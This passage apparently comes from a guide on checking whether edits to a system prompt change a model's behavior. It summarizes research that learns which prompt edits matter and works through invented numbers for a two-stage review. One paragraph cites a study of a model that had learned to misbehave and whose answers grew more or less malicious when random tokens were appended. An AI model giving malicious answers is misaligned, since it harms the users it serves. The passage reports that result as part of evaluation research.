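A language model that reads both versions could catch bans written in plain words. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) found that cosine distance was mostly unrelated to people's ratings of how strong an edit was, and used a language model with written criteria to rate the edits instead. People can also flag edits, under the restyling committee's minority rule.

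### Learning from behavior which edits matter

A list of suspicious words reflects what people expect to matter. Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, had software learn this from a model's behavior. An *atomic concept edit* adds, removes or replaces one idea in a prompt, for instance by turning a man in a picture request into a woman and adjusting the pronouns to match. The method works as follows:

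1. A language model breaks a prompt into concepts and proposes edits to them.
2. The target model, the one under study, runs on each edited prompt, and an automatic rater records whether its output shows a chosen behavior, such as an answer of fewer than 50 words.
3. A language model writes a list of strategies that tend to produce the behavior and strategies that don't.
4. Another model uses the list to predict the results of edits, and the software revises the list in response to its mistakes.

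The researchers call the finished list a constitution, although it describes how a model reacts to edits rather than how it should behave. With the list, the predicting model was right about 87% to 97% of the time on answer length, 91% to 92% on whether a picture matched its description, and 67% to 78% on whether an edit would make a model fail a math problem. Random guessing would be right about half the time because the researchers balanced the examples.

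Revising the list helped most where the answer wasn't obvious. It improved predictions on math by 5 to 14 percentage points, but predictions on answer length were already about as good with the initial list. The lists also differed between models. Adding irrelevant variables to a math problem confused GPT-5 but had little effect on Gemini 2.5 or o4-mini, so a list learned on one model may mislead a team that uses another.

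Edits guided by the list also produced the chosen behavior more often. The paper calls this a 1.86-fold boost, but its figures show an average increase of 186%, which nearly triples the success rate. Much of that average comes from one model, which rose from 10% to 87% on math.

The method has not been shown to work for screening changes to a system prompt. It was applied to single requests and looked for edits that produce one chosen behavior, while a prompt reviewer wants to know about any unwanted change. It also inherits the automatic rater's errors. But once the list exists, reviewers can use it to predict the effect of a new edit without running the target model, so it could plausibly replace a fixed set of flags.

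Two other results favor learning from behavior over just reading the text. Subasic and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a judge's first verdict would match the majority of its verdicts under all five wordings. In an early comparison, the trained classifiers scored between 84% and 91%, averaged over stable and unstable verdicts, while a Llama model not trained for the task scored 49%, no better than guessing. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that adding a few random tokens to the end of questions changed how malicious the answers were from a model that had learned to misbehave. Distance between the model's internal states did not reliably predict the change, but a pattern in those states fitted to its behavior did.

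A parcel company could start a small version of this by recording every edit it tests and the result. A few dozen entries are too few to train a classifier, but they could show, for example, that changes to the line about dubious callers nearly always change the current model's behavior, while changes to the greeting never have.

### A two-stage check in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company makes 100 edits in a year and 10 of them are substantive. Its text rule flags 40 edits, including 8 of the substantive ones. The company then runs behavioral tests on the flagged edits. These tests have an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

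Of the edits tested, the tests should confirm 6.4 of the 8 substantive ones (8 × 0.8) and wrongly flag 1.6 of the 32 cosmetic ones (32 × 0.05). Another 3.6 substantive edits should go undetected, 2 because the text rule excludes them from testing and 1.6 because the tests miss them. More test runs would catch some of the 1.6 but none of the 2.

The table compares this plan with some alternatives. Cost is in units of one ordinary test.

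| Plan | Cost | Substantive edits found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 100 edits | 100 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Test 40 edits chosen at random | 40 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Test the 40 flagged edits | 40 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Test the flagged edits and 10 random others | 50 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Test the flagged edits with a 95% chance of detection | 66 | 7.6 | 1.6 |

Using the text rule to choose which 40 edits to test doubles the number of behavioral changes found, although four out of five of the edits it flags are false alarms. Making those 40 tests more sensitive finds almost as many changes as testing every edit, with two-thirds of the effort. These gains depend on the rule flagging 8 of the 10 edits that change behavior. If it flagged only 4, testing the flagged edits would find 3.2 changes on average, no more than testing 40 edits at random.

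The company can't know how many substantive edits the rule catches unless it tests some that the rule didn't flag. Ten random tests a year will rarely find one, since only 2 of the 60 unflagged edits are substantive. Their main use is to estimate how many the rule misses. If the tests report a change in a share *s* of the sampled edits, the estimated share that is really substantive is

(*s* − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

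In 100 such tests, the company should expect about 7.5 reported changes, of which 4.8 would be false alarms. The formula converts the 7.5% reported rate into the true rate of 3.3%, but with only 100 tests, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0% to about 10%.

Repeating the test on the edits with a reported change would remove nearly all the false alarms and leave about two real misses. Each miss is an example of a kind of edit that the company's rule should flag in future.

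The assumed 80% chance of detection may be too high for unflagged edits, because detecting a change requires inputs that bring it out. If an instruction about tone contains no suspicious word, the company may also have no test conversation in which the tone matters. The open-ended search that Pope and colleagues built would suit these edits better.
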